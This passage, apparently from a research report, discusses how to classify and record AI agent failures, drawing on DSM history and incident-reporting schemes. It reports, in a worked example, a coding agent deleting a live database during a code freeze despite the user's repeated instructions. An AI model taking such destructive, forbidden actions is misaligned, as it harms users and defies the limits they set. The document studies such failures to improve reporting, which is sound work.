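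The DSM's categories also spread for reasons that had little to do with evidence. Bowker and Star describe psychoanalysts whose theory rejected DSM terms but who had to use them to get paid by insurers, and who then began using them with each other. According to *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology*, researchers have protested against requirements to use DSM categories that don't fit their hypotheses about the brain. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* calls it "startling" that later research failed to validate the categories.

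Psychiatry also gained a lot from the DSM. *Problem-sustaining patterns* credits the greater reliability of the DSM and the International Classification of Diseases with helping to establish evidence-based treatment, including decades of research on which interventions help with which diagnoses. Without shared categories, researchers in two hospitals would have struggled to tell whether they were treating the same disorder.

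Some critics doubt even that the DSM is reliable. *Book Review*, which discusses Vanheule's *Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited*, quotes Vanheule's point that researchers could calculate kappa, a measure of agreement between clinicians, for only 20 of the 347 categories in the fifth edition. If that is right, most of the manual's categories became official without a test of whether clinicians could agree on them. Psychiatrists needed some shared categories, so the main mistake was probably requiring people to use them before anyone had shown what they predicted.

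### A test for "too early"

The psychiatric case suggests a testable definition of a premature distinction, which is one that becomes mandatory before it predicts a failure's cause, recurrence or remedy.

The distinction is mandatory if a regulator, database or journal rejects records that omit it. To test whether it predicts anything, researchers should have coders label new failures without knowing what happened next, then check whether the labels help forecast which change in a restored run would have prevented the failure, whether the failure will recur, or which repair will work.

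Suppose coders divide 150 failed tool calls into 50 outages, 50 calls to the wrong tool and 50 calls with a wrong argument. A week later, developers rerun the same tasks.

| Label | Failures | Failed the same way a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | 50 | 4 |
| Wrong tool | 50 | 34 |
| Wrong argument | 50 | 36 |

A database could reasonably require reports to separate outages from the agent's own mistakes, because that distinction predicts recurrence very well. Separating choosing the wrong tool from giving a tool the wrong arguments doesn't predict recurrence as well, and if the two errors also had the same causes and responded to the same repairs, requiring separate categories for them would be premature. Anyone could still record the difference voluntarily.

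Among published schemes, the distinction between faults inside and outside the agent probably comes closest to passing, but the evidence from Li and colleagues about repairs is limited even there.

One of the OECD's seven mandatory fields looks premature by this standard. It records how the AI system relates to the incident, with options such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error". Perset and colleagues selected their criteria because several existing systems used them or because they added useful information, but neither reason shows that the criteria predict anything. Medical coders have also found it hard to agree on the causes of an incident. The European Commission's template is more cautious, according to Sidhu and colleagues, because people filing a report at first give only the likely cause and leave the definitive root cause to the final report.

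The test isn't suitable for every database field. A regulator needs to know whether somebody died, even if this doesn't help predict the next failure. Rare failures are a harder problem, because each team may have too few cases to test a distinction until many teams have recorded it. Database maintainers could make the field for that distinction optional for a fixed period, then use the pooled cases to decide whether to require, revise or drop it.

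### Standards that nobody chose

A field without an official standard can still end up with fixed categories. MAST is already a kind of default. Later teams compare their categories with it, give its definitions to language models that label traces, and repeat its percentages. Bowker and Star observe that the best standard need not win, and that standards often succeed because many people already use them. An unofficial default also has problems that an official one might avoid. The two versions of MAST in circulation use different group names, and people outside the Berkeley team have no formal way to propose a change.

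This is a good reason not to treat the present situation as neutral, but it doesn't justify a mandatory ontology. Researchers who found MAST unsuitable have departed from it without needing permission. Dong and colleagues split one of its modes, So and colleagues rearranged its groups, and Cemri and colleagues generated a new taxonomy for each system. A mandatory scheme would make such changes harder. A voluntary standard with a named maintainer, numbered versions and a public way to propose changes would improve on the current default and still leave researchers free not to use the standard.

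### Partial standards

Researchers can also standardise some parts of a failure record and leave the rest open. Bowker and Star use the term "boundary object" for something that several groups can share because its structure is loose in common use, and that each group structures more tightly for its own work. The options below apply this idea to different parts of the record.

| Option | What it preserves | What it costs |
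|---|---|---|
| Minimal common record | Basic facts that let teams find and compare the same event | Reporters' time; little information about mechanisms |
| Several independent labels per failure | Competing explanations | More coding; each set of labels needs its own test of agreement |
| Published mappings | Existing taxonomies and links to earlier results | Errors in individual cases; new work whenever either taxonomy changes |
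| Versioned codebooks, with old cases recoded | Trends across revisions | Repeated coding; the original evidence has to survive |
| Shared raw traces | Answers to questions nobody has asked yet | Storage, reading time, and risks to privacy and security |

Of these options, mappings take the least work to apply to old studies, but they are the least dependable, as Li and colleagues found when they checked their own table against individual failures. They help identify cases that deserve another look but are much less useful for converting counts.

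Kumar and colleagues combine several of these options in their registry. Each record has a permanent identifier that stays the same when its labels change. Coders can assign more than one OWASP entry to a record, and the 451 records in scope for OWASP's list average 2.14 entries. The researchers marked the other 36 as out of scope instead of forcing them into the nearest category. They also published versioned rules for these assignments, so a later team can see how the researchers chose each label.

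The registry also shows the drawbacks of a shared ontology. In 390 of the 487 records, the public sources have no information on how the safety controls performed, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. Adding a field to a form doesn't produce the information needed to fill it. A second reviewer checked all the labels but could see the first person's choices, so the researchers rightly report no agreement figure. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which is a reason for another team to recode a sample.

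Versioning a shared ontology helps researchers track trends only if somebody recodes old cases. Suppose a team labels 100 of 500 failures "tool misuse" in the first year, then narrows the definition. In the second year, it finds 90 cases in another 500 failures. Tool misuse seems to have fallen from 20% to 18% of failures. But if the team recodes the first year's failures and only 60 meet the new definition, tool misuse has risen from 12% to 18%. Recoding a random sample of old cases would usually be enough to detect a change of this size.

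A team can recode failures only if it still has the original evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends a design for the memory that agents carry between sessions that would also suit failure labels. Software saves an original record that nobody can alter, and a separate program extracts information from it and notes which version of the rules it used. When the rules change, the program extracts everything again. If a summary had replaced the original, the program couldn't recover the details that the summary left out.

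Raw traces are the most valuable material to share and the hardest to obtain from deployed agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that voluntary incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning), which could help explain how an attack succeeded. Traces may also contain customers' names or a company's code, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data. Teams can publish most benchmark traces without these problems. For deployed agents, giving a few vetted researchers access is probably more realistic than publishing the traces.

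### One deletion as a minimal record

The table records the Replit agent's deletion of a live database, using the OECD's seven mandatory fields plus five more. The entries are illustrative, written as if a researcher had filled in the form from public accounts.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze | Reported |
| Description | The user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. It deleted the database and later acknowledged this | Reported |
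| Relation to the AI system | Direct cause | Provisional judgement |
| Submitter | Researcher who was not involved | Known |
| Supporting material | The user's account on X; registry record AIR-2025-0061 | Known |
| Severity | Incident | Provisional judgement |
| Type of harm | Economic or property | Reported |
| *Added:* date | July 2025 | Reported |
| *Added:* system and version | Replit's coding agent, version unknown | Partly known |
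| *Added:* human approval | The user delegated the task but did not approve each command | Reported |
| *Added:* permissions | The agent could delete the live database; the rest is unknown | Inferred from the deletion |
| *Added:* original trace | Not attached | Known |

The "basis" column follows a suggestion by Sidhu and colleagues, who want reporters to say whether each answer is known, estimated or unknown. An explicit "unknown" prevents the common mistake of treating a blank as an answer. If most reporters left the permissions field blank and an analyst read every blank as "no restrictions", the data would seem to show that most incidents involve unrestricted agents.

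Failure modes belong in a list separate from the facts, with the codebook's version and the coder's name beside each label. A MAST coder could add "disobey task specification", and a coder using Wang and colleagues' scheme could add "insufficient control". Both labels could stay, and someone could add a third years later without changing the facts.

The date and the system's name are important for identifying duplicate reports, but the OECD makes both optional. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates, which they found partly by matching vendors and dates. If two people reported the Replit deletion under different titles and filled in only the mandatory fields, a database could easily count it twice.

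Describing human approval in words is safer than using a scale because the existing scales differ. Wang and colleagues use two levels of autonomy. Kumar and colleagues use four and call this agent "semi-autonomous". The OECD's four levels are different, and a coder could justify either of the top two for this agent. A later coder can translate "did not approve each command" into any of these scales, but can't reliably translate "semi-autonomous" into the others.

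The record still doesn't explain the failure. One developer might blame the model for ignoring an instruction, while another might blame the platform for letting an agent reach a live database during a freeze. The two explanations suggest different repairs, and deciding between them would require the trace and probably some experiments.

### Uses that need stability and uses that need freedom

Regulation needs stable definitions because a company has to know in advance what it must report. Under the AI Act, the reporting deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. If those categories changed every few months, so would the company's legal duties. Legal definitions should therefore be few, change rarely and mainly concern what happened and who suffered harm.

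Legal categories are less suitable for research, partly because people who file reports have reasons to prefer some labels. Bowker and Star describe countries where a death certificate has a public part for the funeral director and an anonymous part for statisticians. A doctor there can spare the family by writing "heart failure" on the first and "syphilis" on the second. A company that must report a failure to a regulator has a similar motive to choose the mildest label that fits. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the purpose of a reporting system and the anonymity of its reporters among seven design choices. A system meant for learning could reasonably differ from one meant for enforcement, for example by accepting confidential reports that carry no penalty.

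Researchers also need stable categories to track trends, but only for the failures they want to follow. A short list of categories that have passed the test for cause, recurrence or remedy would be enough, as long as someone recodes old cases after each revision. Finding rare failures depends more on permanent identifiers and searchable descriptions, like those in which NHS England found the penicillamine mistakes.

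Discovery requires the most freedom, because researchers reading the first traces from a new kind of agent must be able to invent a category and abandon it within days. A shared scheme can still help by showing where it no longer fits. The International Classification of Diseases has many entries for cases "not elsewhere classified", but Bowker and Star point out that none of them is a top-level category, so each unclear case stays near the diseases it most resembles. A database of agent failures could likewise have an "other" option under each heading, such as tools or permissions, with space for a description. If similar descriptions began to accumulate under one heading, researchers would know where to look for a new failure mode.
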